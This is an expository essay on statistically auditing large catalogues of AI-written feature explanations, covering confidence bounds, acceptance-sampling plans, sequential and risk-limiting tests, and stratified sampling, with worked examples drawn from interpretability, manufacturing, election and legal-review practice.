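*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) is unusual in publishing exact intervals for samples of this size. The team trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For each of 14 dictionaries, two team members inspected 30 random features and judged whether each had a clear explanation. Judging whether a given explanation is right is a different task, but the arithmetic is the same.

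Kissane and colleagues report that 97% of features (29 of 30) passed in each of their three best GPT-2 small layers. The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 99.9%, so as many as one feature in six might have no clear explanation. In another layer, 77% passed, with an interval from 57.7% to 90.1%. The two intervals overlap, and 30 features per layer are too few to rank most of the layers. The intervals also cover only live features, because Kissane and colleagues removed any feature that did not activate in 100,000 inputs. They also note that the raters' judgements are subjective.

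Combining the layers gives a tighter bound. Going by the rounded percentages, 72 of the 360 GPT-2 features had no clear explanation, which puts the upper bound at about 24%. But the 360 are not quite a simple random sample. Two of the twelve dictionaries are twice as large as the others, and every dictionary contributed 30 features, so a feature in a large dictionary was about half as likely to be selected as one in the others. Weighting the layers by dictionary size lowers the average share of features with a clear explanation only from 80% to 79%. The weighting would have mattered more if the large dictionaries had scored much worse than the rest.

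Readers need to know whether a published interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% risk of error evenly between its lower and upper limits. With one failure in 30, its upper limit is 17.2%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 14.9%. If the sample has no failures, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that software reporting a "95%" interval may then really be giving 97.5% confidence. For 30 reviews with no failures, the upper limit would be 11.6% instead of 9.5%. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would make equally good samples look different.

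The same arithmetic applies to studies that measure agreement between an automated judge and people. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains how the inputs that activate a feature relate to its effect on the model's output. A language model scored these explanations, and two researchers then rated 40 of them without seeing the scores or each other's ratings. One researcher's pass/fail verdicts differed from the automated ones on two features (95% agreement), and the other's differed on three (92.5%). If the 40 had been a simple random sample, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 15% for the first researcher and 18% for the second. Liu and colleagues drew a stratified sample, sampling groups of features separately, so these bounds are only a rough guide.

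| Sample | Failures or disagreements | Observed share | 95% upper bound, if the sample is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 features, hypothetical | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 features, best GPT-2 layers of Kissane and colleagues | 1 | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 40 features, hypothetical | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 40 features, Liu and colleagues, one researcher | 2 | 5% | 14.9% |
| 40 features, Liu and colleagues, other researcher | 3 | 7.5% | 18.3% |
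| 50 features, factual errors of Parkhamchuk and Payne | 2 | 4% | 12.1% |
| 500 explanations, hypothetical | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 500 explanations, hypothetical | 20 | 4% | 5.8% |

An observed error rate of 4% is consistent with a true rate three times as high if the sample has 50 features, but less than one and a half times as high if it has 500. Samples of 30 or 50 are large enough to check whether most features make sense, which is often enough for a paper. They are too small to show that a collection is nearly free of errors, even when reviewers find none in the sample.

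### A bound is not an estimate

The upper bound is pessimistic, so it can mislead anyone who uses it as a best guess. Winkler and colleagues describe how the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false positive rate. Treating that bound as the actual rate would have given too low an estimate of the chance that she had the disorder, 1.8% rather than the 5.3% implied by the statisticians' best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

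Winkler and colleagues would rather have people state what they believed about the rate before seeing the data, then update that belief. This Bayesian approach gives the probability that the error rate is below some value, which a confidence level does not. But when a sample contains no events, the starting belief can strongly influence the answer. For the new contrast agent, several standard ways of expressing "no prior knowledge" give 95% limits from near zero to 1.8%. Starting from the known risk of the old agent, Winkler and colleagues get 0.11%.

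For machine-written explanations, prior knowledge would probably raise the limit. Suppose an auditor starts with a prior equivalent to Parkhamchuk and Payne's result of 2 factual errors in 50, then finds no errors in 299 reviews. The Bayesian calculation gives an 86% chance that the error rate is below 1% and a 95% upper limit of 1.4%. Another auditor could reasonably choose a different prior, for example because the explainer has improved. The Clopper-Pearson bound is a better basis for a published guarantee because people with different priors can still agree on it. Someone who has to act on the result may well want both the bound and the Bayesian estimate.

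If a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the number of errors in a second sample of the same size is four. Multiplying the 3/n bound by n gives three, which is too low, and Tuyl and colleagues note that some writers have made a mistake of this kind. Suppose that two samples of 500 contain four errors between them. The chance that all four fall in the second sample is about 1 in 16, or 6%, which is too high for a 95% limit of three. With five errors, the chance that all fall in the second sample is about 1 in 32, or 3%, so a limit of four is high enough.

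Adding up the upper bounds for several collections also gives an overly pessimistic total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. Say a laboratory has ten dictionaries of 100,000 explanations each and gets 299 clean reviews from every one. Each dictionary has an upper bound of 1%, and adding these bounds allows 10,000 wrong explanations in the million. But the 2,990 clean reviews together support a bound of 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong explanations. Auditors who want a figure for the whole million should calculate it from all the reviews at once.

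### Keeping the sample random until the end

If all 500 sampled explanations are correct, BETA.INV returns an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate, but this bound is valid only if the sample was random. A convenience sample is easy to recognise if the auditors describe it honestly, but it is harder to notice when a sample starts out random and stops being random during the review.

This is most likely to happen when reviewers skip explanations that are hard to judge and draw others in their place. An explanation may be hard to judge because the feature is obscure, for example, or because its examples are in a language that no reviewer reads. Suppose reviewers replace 25 of the original 500 explanations, and all 500 in the final sample pass. They would report an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate, but this covers only explanations that people find easy to judge. The 25 they skipped were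 5% of a random sample, and one would expect the explainer to fail on obscure features.

The safe course is to keep the original 500 and count every unresolved explanation as wrong. With 25 failures in 500, the upper bound is 6.9%, more than ten times the bound obtained by replacing the unresolved explanations. Auditors who find this too strict can keep examining the 25 until they reach a verdict. If they can state in advance which explanations they won't judge, they can also remove those from the sampling frame and report a bound for the rest.

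The bound is also invalid if the laboratory corrects the errors found in the sample and then counts the sample as error-free. If reviewers find three wrong explanations, rewriting them fixes only three in the million. The errors they represented remain among the explanations that nobody read, so the auditors have to calculate the bound from the original three failures.

Drawing a fresh sample after a bad result has a similar effect. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 299 contains no errors about 5% of the time, but someone who draws up to five samples has a 22% chance of finding an error-free one to report. Extending a sample can also raise the risk of a false bound. Auditors might plan 299 reviews, find one error and continue to 473, the sample size required for a 1% bound with one error. If the true rate is 1%, this procedure produces a false 1% bound about 7.6% of the time, because it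 gives them two chances to succeed. They can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by choosing a plan whose calculation allows for a second stage. Readers who see only the final figure can't tell how many attempts it took, so the auditors should publish the planned sample size, the list of drawn explanations and the verdict on each one, including any they would have preferred to replace.

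## Setting a rule for accepting or rejecting a batch

An upper bound shows how bad a collection of explanations could be, but a laboratory still has to decide whether to use the collection. It needs a rule, written before the review, for accepting or rejecting the whole batch based on the number of wrong explanations in the sample. A batch is a set of items that people accept or reject together, in this case all million explanations.

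Manufacturers have used such rules for about a century. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, described how a buyer could keep out poor batches at the lowest inspection cost. They worked at Bell Laboratories, whose staff later helped write the plans for inspecting American war material. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces how those plans became the US military's standard tables. The military has since cancelled that standard, but civilian standards such as ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and ISO 2859 contain similar tables.

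### Two numbers and two risks

The simplest rule consists of a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c. Reviewers check n random explanations, and the batch passes if they find no more than c wrong ones. The usual notation, as in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, is (n, c). If a share p of a large batch is wrong, the chance that it passes is the sum, for i from 0 to c, of

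C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i explanations out of n. Each term is the chance of finding exactly i errors. If c is zero, only the clean-sample formula, (1 − p)^n, remains.

Plotting the chance of passing against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table shows points on the curves of two plans.

| True error rate | Chance of passing (299, 0) | Chance of passing (773, 3) |
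|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Anyone who relies on the explanations runs the risk that a bad batch passes, which statisticians call the consumer's risk. A batch with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing under either plan, so a pass under either one supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of the batch is wrong. The team that wrote the explanations runs the risk that a good batch fails, called the producer's risk. A batch with a 0.1% error rate fails the (299, 0) plan about 26% of the time but the (773, 3) plan less than 1% of the time.

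The larger sample takes 161 hours to review instead of 62, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a batch fails. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives sampling rules for inspectors who, after rejecting a batch, check every remaining item and correct the faulty ones. In one example, a factory with a usual defect rate of 0.45% makes batches of 1,000 pieces, and the rule must reject 90% of batches with 3% defects. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed would do this, but it would also reject 29% of the factory's normal batches. Counting the full inspections that follow, inspectors would check an average of 340 pieces per batch. With a sample of 170 and two defects allowed, they would check only 205, though even larger samples would add more checking than they save.

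By the same calculation, the larger sample requires far fewer reviews for a batch of a million explanations. If the true error rate is 0.1% and a failure leads to a full review, (299, 0) requires about 259,000 reviews on average and (773, 3) about 8,800. But Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors could check every piece if they had to, and no laboratory will spend 208,000 hours on a failed batch. The obvious alternative is to write the explanations again, but this causes the most serious problem with these rules.

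### The acceptable quality limit

Many industrial plans start from the producer's risk. They are built around the acceptable quality limit, or AQL, an error rate at which a batch should nearly always pass. Under *7 CFR Part 43*, a US federal regulation on sampling plans, batches exactly at the limit pass about 95% of the time. The consumer needs the plan to catch a higher error rate, which Dodge and Romig called the lot tolerance. The lot tolerance is 1% in both plans above.

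A batch that "passed at an AQL of 1%" can have an error rate above 1%. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses the example plan (134, 3), in which reviewers check 134 items and pass the batch if they find at most three errors. A large batch with 1% errors has a 95% chance of passing, so the plan is reasonable for an AQL of 1%. But a batch with 3% errors would pass 43% of the time, and one with 5% errors would pass 9% of the time. If reviewers found three errors and passed the batch, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 5.7%.

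The military tables partly make up for this weakness by taking a supplier's record into account. NIST explains that they assume a producer submits many batches and the buyer switches to a stricter plan when quality slips. A supplier who keeps sending batches with 3% errors would soon face the stricter plan. A laboratory that publishes one catalogue of explanations has no such record. For isolated batches, *MIL STD 105D* cautions users to consult the operating characteristic curves to find a plan with enough protection.

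A laboratory should therefore first choose the error rate it wants to catch, based on how people will use the explanations, and then check how few errors a batch must contain to pass comfortably. To have a 95% chance of passing, a batch of a million explanations could contain at most about 170 errors under (299, 0) and about 1,770 under (773, 3). Both limits are far below any error rate in the published studies. At the 4% rate of plain factual errors that Parkhamchuk and Payne found, a batch would almost certainly fail either plan. A laboratory that uses either plan today should expect a failure and decide beforehand how to respond.

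### Deciding while the review is under way

Reviewers who find an error can check more explanations without invalidating the bound if they planned the second sample together with the first, as Dodge and Romig did. For example, reviewers could check 340 explanations and pass the batch if all are correct. If exactly one is wrong, they check 188 more, all of which must be correct. If two or more of the first 340 are wrong, the batch fails. A batch with 1% errors then has a 3.3% chance of passing at the first stage and a 1.7% chance at the second, for a total of 5%. A batch with 0.1% errors passes 91% of the time, after 386 reviews on average.

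Reviewers can also decide after each explanation whether to accept the batch, reject it, or keep checking. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, with the risk of each wrong choice set in advance. The laboratory picks a good error rate, 0.1%, and a bad one, 1%, and sets both risks at 5%. After each explanation, reviewers update the ratio of how probable the results so far would be under the good rate to how probable they would be under the bad rate.

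The ratio starts at 1. A correct explanation has a probability of 0.999 at the good rate and 0.99 at the bad one, so each correct explanation multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091. A wrong explanation is ten times as likely at the bad rate, so it divides the ratio by 10. The review continues until the ratio either reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the batch passes, or falls to 1/19, and the batch fails.

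If there are no errors, the number of reviews needed to pass is

ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.9444 / 0.00905 = 325.4,

which rounds up to 326. One error costs as much evidence as ln 10 / 0.00905, or about 254, correct explanations can supply. A review with one error therefore ends in a pass at about 580 explanations and one with two errors at about 835, if the rest are correct. The batch fails if the second error comes within the first 185 reviews, or the third within the first 440.

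| Plan | Average reviews at a 0.1% error rate | Chance of passing at 0.1% | Chance of passing at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (299, 0) | 299 | 74% | 5% |
| 340, then 188 more after one error | 386 | 91% | 5% |
| Wald's test | a little over 400 | 98% | 5% |
| (773, 3) | 773 | 99% | 5% |

Wald's test protects good batches nearly as well as (773, 3) with a little over half the reviews. On a batch with 1% errors, it takes about 250 reviews on average. ISO (2006), the international standard for sequential plans like this one, recommends them for high-quality products because fixed samples become prohibitively large. Some users respond to the large samples by accepting higher risks or giving up acceptance sampling.

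The main drawback is that the length of the review is unpredictable. If a batch's error rate falls between the two chosen rates, say at 0.4%, the ratio can stay between the thresholds for a long time, so a laboratory may want to set a maximum number of reviews and fail any batch that reaches it without a decision. Wald's thresholds are also slightly approximate. By the calculation here, a batch with 1% errors passes about 5.1% of the time. An auditor who needs a strict 5% can replace 19 with 20, which raises the number of clean reviews needed to pass to 332.

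### Election audits and bounds that allow peeking

Election officials use the same mathematics to check vote counts. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

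Their simplest version is Wald's test. Suppose the reported winner received 60% of the votes. The auditors allow one percentage point for small errors, so they compare a true share of 59% with a tie at 50%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the running ratio by 0.59/0.50 = 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit ends when the ratio exceeds 9.9, which takes 14 ballots if all of them are for the winner. On average, it takes about 120 ballots if the winner's share is 60%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed California's 2008 presidential result with roughly 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast.

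Only part of this guarantee, the limit on false certification, carries over to explanations. If the error rate is 1% or more, the batch has at most the chosen chance of ever passing, and a laboratory can stop at any point and reject the batch without raising that chance. An election audit also has a large chance of correcting a wrong outcome, because the auditors can fall back on a full count, but that fallback isn't available for a million explanations.

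Wald's rule gives a decision to accept or reject, but an auditor may prefer a bound that stays valid however often people look at it, unlike an ordinary bound, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs such bounds. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each draw, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Reviewers can therefore stop sampling for any reason, including that they are satisfied with the current bound.

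The method can be thought of as a series of bets. To test whether the error rate could be 1%, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each review at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If that is the true rate, the gambler can't expect to gain anything, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the auditor rules out 1% at the 95% confidence level. The auditor tests every other candidate rate the same way, and the bound at any moment is the highest rate not yet ruled out. Wald's running ratio is the wealth of one such gambler, which is why the strict threshold is 20.

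The gambler's bets depend on a starting assumption about which error rates are likely, which the auditors must choose before the review. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that a poor choice makes the bound wider but never invalid. In this respect the method is safer than the Bayesian estimates discussed earlier, where an optimistic assumption can produce a limit that is too low. After 500 clean reviews, the ordinary bound is 0.60%. The bound that allows peeking is 1.8% if the auditors assume all error rates are equally likely, and 0.68% if they assume a spread of rates that averages 0.1%. Under the second assumption, the bound reaches 1% after 327 clean reviews, only 28 more than the fixed plan needs.

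*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits, and its proof also works for explanations. Suppose the auditors pass a batch as soon as the whole interval lies below 1%. If the true error rate is 1% or higher, they can pass the batch only when the interval misses the true rate. The chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, so the chance of a false pass is also at most 5%.

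*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops audits of this type for accounting, in the case where an AI system has already predicted which transactions contain errors. Good predictions reduce the human work, and the guarantee holds even if the predictions are worthless. Audits of explanations should use automated scores in the same way, because a high score proves little.

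### Regenerating a batch until it passes

All these guarantees apply to one batch and one planned review. The easiest way to invalidate them is to regenerate the explanations and draw a new sample after every failure. Factories have reason to avoid this because a new batch of telephone parts costs money, but writing a million explanations costs about $200 by the estimate of Paulo and colleagues, far less than the review.

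Suppose a laboratory's pipeline always gets 1% of explanations wrong. Under a plan with a 5% risk, testing five new batches gives it about a 23% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95^5), much the same as drawing five samples from a single batch. The chance depends only on the error rate, so it doesn't matter whether the new batches contain the same errors or different ones. With (299, 0), the laboratory would need about 20 batches on average to get a pass. Reviewers can reject a batch at the first error, so each batch takes only about 95 reviews on average. The whole effort would take roughly 1,900 reviews, or 400 hours, plus $4,000 for writing the explanations. The laboratory could then publish a random sample of 299 explanations with no errors, and readers could not tell that the claimed 95% confidence did not hold.

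Dodge and Romig's procedure doesn't allow resampling a failed batch until it passes. A batch that fails goes to full inspection, and the calculation already accounts for the second sample in their two-stage plans. In an election, the full count serves the same purpose as full inspection. A laboratory can't check everything, so it has to limit the number of tries or use larger samples to account for them.

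The rule should let the laboratory regenerate a rejected batch, as long as the reviewers draw a new sample and the reported confidence accounts for earlier failures. A failed review may show, for example, that the prompt leads the explainer to ignore rare contexts, and a corrected prompt may well produce a better batch. The new sample is needed because a prompt tuned on 299 particular features may do unusually well on those features.

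The simplest correction is a risk budget. The laboratory sets a total risk of passing a bad batch, say 5%, and divides it among the tries. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tries are independent. With five tries at 1% each, every try needs 459 clean reviews. A laboratory that doesn't want to fix the number of tries can halve the risk each time:

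| Try | Share of the risk | Clean reviews needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 505 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 574 |
| 5 | 0.15625% | 643 |

These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the laboratory continues. The correction adds only about 69 reviews with each further try. Laboratories can also divide the 5% in other ways, for example by running Wald's test with a higher threshold each time.

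A risk budget works only if the laboratory counts every try. A try is any review that could have led to the batch becoming the published catalogue, including one that reviewers abandoned after an early error. Each try uses up part of the budget, even if the laboratory gives the new batch a different name or calls the review an informal check. Otherwise, a laboratory could run several informal checks and call only the successful one an audit. Experiments on a few features during development are harmless if the later audit uses a fresh sample and its own full plan.

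For this reason, the rules must be written and dated before anyone draws the sample. They should state the error rate to catch, the sample sizes and acceptance numbers, how the risk is split among tries, and what happens after a failure. Lindeman and Stark likewise require officials to settle how to interpret unclear ballots before an audit begins. The list of failed tries is probably the most useful item for someone judging a published bound. If a laboratory reports a pass without mentioning earlier tries, a reader who suspects there were k failures can multiply the stated risk by k + 1 to get a cautious figure. After four unreported failures, a stated confidence of 95% becomes at least 75%, or 77% if the tries were independent.

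### Where one batch ends and the next begins

Dodge and Romig defined a batch, which they called a lot, as a collection of pieces from a common source offered for acceptance at one time. They advised inspectors not to combine products that differ in raw materials or manufacturing conditions. In its specification, the standards organisation ASTM similarly asks for units of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time.

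Explanations have a common source if they share one explainer model, one prompt and one version of the model under study, including its feature dictionary. They must also share the text that supplies the example snippets and the rule for selecting them, since both affect the explainer's input. A new batch begins when any of these changes. Some changes are easy to miss, such as an update to an explainer accessed through another company's service, so the laboratory should record the exact version with every explanation.

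A bound on the error rate across the million explanations is valid even if ten different explainers wrote them, but a mixed batch can pass when one part has a much higher error rate than the whole. Suppose a current explainer wrote 950,000 explanations and got 0.1% wrong, while an older one wrote the other 50,000 and got 10% wrong. The batch would contain 5,950 errors, or about 0.6%, and would pass (773, 3) about a third of the time. The conclusion that less than 1% of the batch is wrong would be true, but anyone who looked up one of the older explanations would still have a one in ten chance of reading a wrong one.

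Explanations the pipeline writes later, such as those for a new model's dictionary, were not in the sampling frame and need their own review.

Splitting the work into too many batches adds a lot of reviewing, however. Treating a million explanations as 100 batches, each under the (299, 0) rule, takes 29,900 reviews, or about 6,200 hours. One batch per pipeline is usually enough for a claim about the whole catalogue, and groups that matter more can have separate rules. The laboratory must also set the batch boundaries before the review. If it fails a batch, removes the layer that contained the errors and passes the rest based on the same sample, it has chosen the batch to fit the result.

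## Putting more reviews where errors are likelier or costlier

A simple random sample gives each of the million explanations the same chance of review, but a laboratory usually has some idea of where the errors are. Explanations with low automated scores are more likely to be wrong, and a wrong explanation of an important feature can do more harm than one of a trivial feature. Auditors can review more of these explanations and still report a valid error rate if they group explanations by score or importance, choose at random within each group, and correct for the unequal chances of review.

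### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, auditors divide the population into groups called strata, with every explanation in exactly one stratum, and draw a separate random sample from each. They can divide by anything they know about every explanation before the review, such as its layer or its automated score. If W is a stratum's share of the population and q is the share of its sample that reviewers find wrong, the estimated error rate for two strata is

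W₁ × q₁ + W₂ × q₂,

with one more term for each further stratum.

Suppose a laboratory has a million explanations and flags the 10,000 with the lowest scores. If 20% of the flagged explanations and 0.1% of the other 990,000 are wrong, there are 2,000 + 990 = 2,990 errors in total, a rate of about 0.3%. Auditors who reviewed 500 explanations from each group and pooled the results without weights would expect about 100 errors in 1,000 reviews and report a rate of about 10%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the million would give, on average, 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%.

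The simplest way to divide the reviews is proportional allocation, in which each stratum gets reviews according to its size. Out of 1,000 reviews, 10 would go to the flagged group. Neyman (1934) showed that the estimate is most precise if the auditors also consider how much the items in each stratum vary. Under Neyman allocation, a stratum's share of the reviews is proportional to N × S, where N is its size and S is its standard deviation. For pass/fail verdicts, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half of the explanations are wrong and close to zero when nearly all are right. In the example, the products are

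flagged: 10,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 4,000

others: 990,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 31,291.

The flagged group therefore gets 4,000 / 35,291, or about 11%, of the reviews, although it holds only 1% of the explanations. With n reviews, the variance of the estimate is (35,291 / 1,000,000)² / n, or 0.00125/n. For a simple random sample, it is 0.00299 × 0.99701 / n, or 0.00298/n. Neyman allocation needs about 42% as many reviews as simple random sampling for the same precision.

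| How the auditors divide the reviews | Share going to the flagged group | Reviews that match 1,000 simple random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional allocation | 1% | 868 |
| Halfway between proportional and Neyman | 6% | 437 |
| Neyman allocation | 11% | 418 |
| Half to each group | 50% | 668 |
| Nearly all to the flagged group | 90% | 3,290 |

To use Neyman's formula, auditors need to know the error rates they are trying to measure. Neyman suggested estimating the spread in a preliminary enquiry, as the Institute for Social Problems did for a survey of Polish workers. Rough guesses are usually good enough. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, which studies compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation, proves that precision hardly changes near the best compromise. In the example, going only halfway from proportional to Neyman allocation requires about 19 extra reviews.

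Neyman warned that an adjustment based on a bad guess may still do worse than proportional sampling. Auditors who sent 90% of their reviews to the flagged group would need over three times as many reviews as they would with no strata, because the few left for the 990,000 other explanations would make that part of the estimate very uncertain.

The formula also needs some practical corrections, which Wright (2016) works out for the US Census Bureau in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, and it can assign a stratum more reviews than the stratum has items. For 100,000 reviews, it would assign 11,334 to the 10,000 flagged explanations. Every stratum needs at least two reviews, because one verdict isn't enough to estimate spread. If reviews in some strata take longer, auditors can divide each stratum's N × S by the square root of the time per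 review. Low-scoring explanations may well be harder to judge, and if they took four times as long, the flagged group's share would fall from 11% to 6%.

Auditors who don't know how many reviews they can afford can fix the order of review in advance. Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* describes such a plan, prompted by an audit of a government database. It specifies which stratum each successive item comes from, so that the estimate has the smallest possible variance for its cost wherever the review stops. Here, the reviewers would take roughly one flagged explanation for every eight others. They could stop when the money ran out, but stopping because they liked the result would invalidate an ordinary bound.

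### Why the upper bound gains less

Neyman allocation makes the estimate more precise, but it may barely tighten the upper bound. In a typical simple random sample of 1,000, reviewers would find three errors, which gives a 95% bound of about 0.8%. With Neyman allocation, they might find 23 errors among 113 flagged explanations and one among the 887 others. A safe way to combine the two groups is to allow each a 2.5% risk and add the weighted bounds. The flagged group then has a bound of about 29% and the others about 0.63%, for a total of

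0.01 × 29% + 0.99 × 0.63% = 0.9%.

This is slightly worse than the bound from the simple sample. Adding bounds is pessimistic, but a better method of combining them could not help much. Even if the auditors knew that exactly 20% of the flagged group was wrong, the total would be 0.73%. Most of the bound comes from possible undetected errors among the other 990,000 explanations, and that part depends on how many of those explanations people read.

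The same problem arises if the laboratory reviews every flagged explanation. This takes about 2,080 hours and, if reviewers make no mistakes, finds all 2,000 errors in the group. Correcting them fixes the whole stratum, unlike correcting only the errors found in a sample. But the work provides no information about the other 990,000 explanations. If people then check 3,000 of those and find no errors, the upper bound on their error rate is about 0.1%, so up to about 990 wrong explanations may remain. At the 0.1% error rate assumed here, however, 3,000 reviews would all pass only 5% of the time. Reviewers would more typically find three errors, which would raise the bound to about 2,560 wrong explanations.

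Leaving out the low-rate group altogether would exclude the third of the errors that are outside the flagged group. These errors may also be of a different kind, since the automated score missed them. Neyman raised both concerns about a similar case, in which workers made up 60% of the population in one stratum and 5% in another. He doubted that dropping the second stratum was always advisable, because it might contain as many workers in total as the first, and their family conditions might be very different.

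### Sampling what the software discarded

Lawyers face this problem when a court case requires them to find the relevant documents in a huge collection. Software helps them decide which documents to read, and they can check the rest by drawing a random sample and counting the relevant documents in it. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates this share or puts an upper bound on it. In the strictest version, "accept on zero", the lawyers stop only if the sample contains no relevant documents (an acceptance number of zero).

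Reviewing 3,000 unflagged explanations is an elusion test in which wrong explanations take the place of relevant documents. A low result can sound more reassuring than it should because the unread pile is so large. With 2,000 errors found and up to 990 remaining, the laboratory may have missed a third of all the errors even though elusion is at most 0.1%. (How well a screen catches errors that are rare to begin with is a further problem.)

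*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" in the legal field on samples of 2,399 documents, because that is enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. A margin of two percentage points is of little use when the rate is near 0.1%, since two percent of 990,000 explanations is 19,800. If the sample contains no errors, the exact upper bound is much tighter, at 0.125%, or about 1,240 explanations. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic against bad statistics in legal review, Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue that stating a margin of error obscures the sample size and makes the results look more precise than they are. They say samples of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

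They also complain that vendors often test only the documents their software rejected, leaving out those a keyword search removed earlier. If the search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant documents that remain, the whole process finds only 42%. An elusion test therefore has to sample from everything discarded at any stage. For a catalogue of explanations, that includes features the laboratory dropped before scoring because they were rarely active.

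Grossman and Cormack also warn that the error has no limit if reviewers know, or can guess, how a document was classified before. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answers. Auditors should therefore mix some flagged explanations into the sample and, as Barez and colleagues recommend, not tell reviewers which ones were flagged.

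When an elusion test fails, lawyers commonly add the sample to the software's training data, review more documents and test again until they pass. Lewis and colleagues show that this biases the result, because the process tends to stop when a lucky sample contains unusually few of the relevant documents the software missed. A laboratory that kept enlarging its flagged group and retesting the rest would have the same problem as one that regenerated its explanations after every failure, and would need the same kind of risk budget.

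### Separate guarantees for separate groups

As with a batch from several explainers, an overall bound can hide one bad group. If the million explanations cover 20 layers, with 50,000 in each, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that one in five explanations in a single layer is wrong. Anyone studying that layer would want a separate bound for it.

A laboratory could review 299 explanations in each layer and claim a 1% bound for every layer with a clean sample. Each claim would have 95% confidence, but the 20 claims together would not. If every layer had an error rate of exactly 1%, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To be 95% confident that all the published claims are true, the laboratory can divide the 5% risk by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each layer. The number of clean reviews per layer is then

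ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 = 596.1,

which rounds up to 597. That comes to 11,940 reviews in all, or about 2,490 hours, against 299 reviews and 62 hours for one overall claim.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean reviews per layer | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The million as a whole is below 1% | about 15, by chance | 299 |
| All 20 layers are below 1%, published only if every sample is clean | 299 | 5,980 |
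| Every layer on a published list of passes is below 1% | 597 | 11,940 |

The laboratory can do fewer reviews if it will publish only when all 20 samples are clean. In that case 299 reviews per layer are enough, because a layer with an error rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. But this plan is unlikely to succeed. If the true rate were 0.1% in every layer, all 5,980 reviews would be clean only about once in 400 attempts. With 597 reviews per layer and each layer judged separately, each would pass 55% of the time, and the laboratory could expect to publish bounds for about 11 of the 20.

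Most of the extra reviews come from the number of groups, because a review in one layer provides no information about another. Dividing the risk only doubles the sample in each layer. Separate guarantees therefore make sense only for very few groups. A laboratory mainly worried about deception-related features could put those in one stratum and everything else in another. Two joint claims of 1% would take 368 clean reviews each, or 736 in total.

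### Sampling in proportion to importance

Stratified sampling treats all the explanations within a group as equally important. Financial auditors have a finer method, monetary-unit sampling, for accounts in which a few invoices are much larger than the rest. They draw individual dollars at random and check the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $50,000 invoice is 500 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one. If the invoices add up to $10 million and 299 randomly drawn dollars all lead to correct invoices, the auditors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the money, or $100,000, is in wrong invoices, but they can't conclude that less than 1% of the invoices are wrong.

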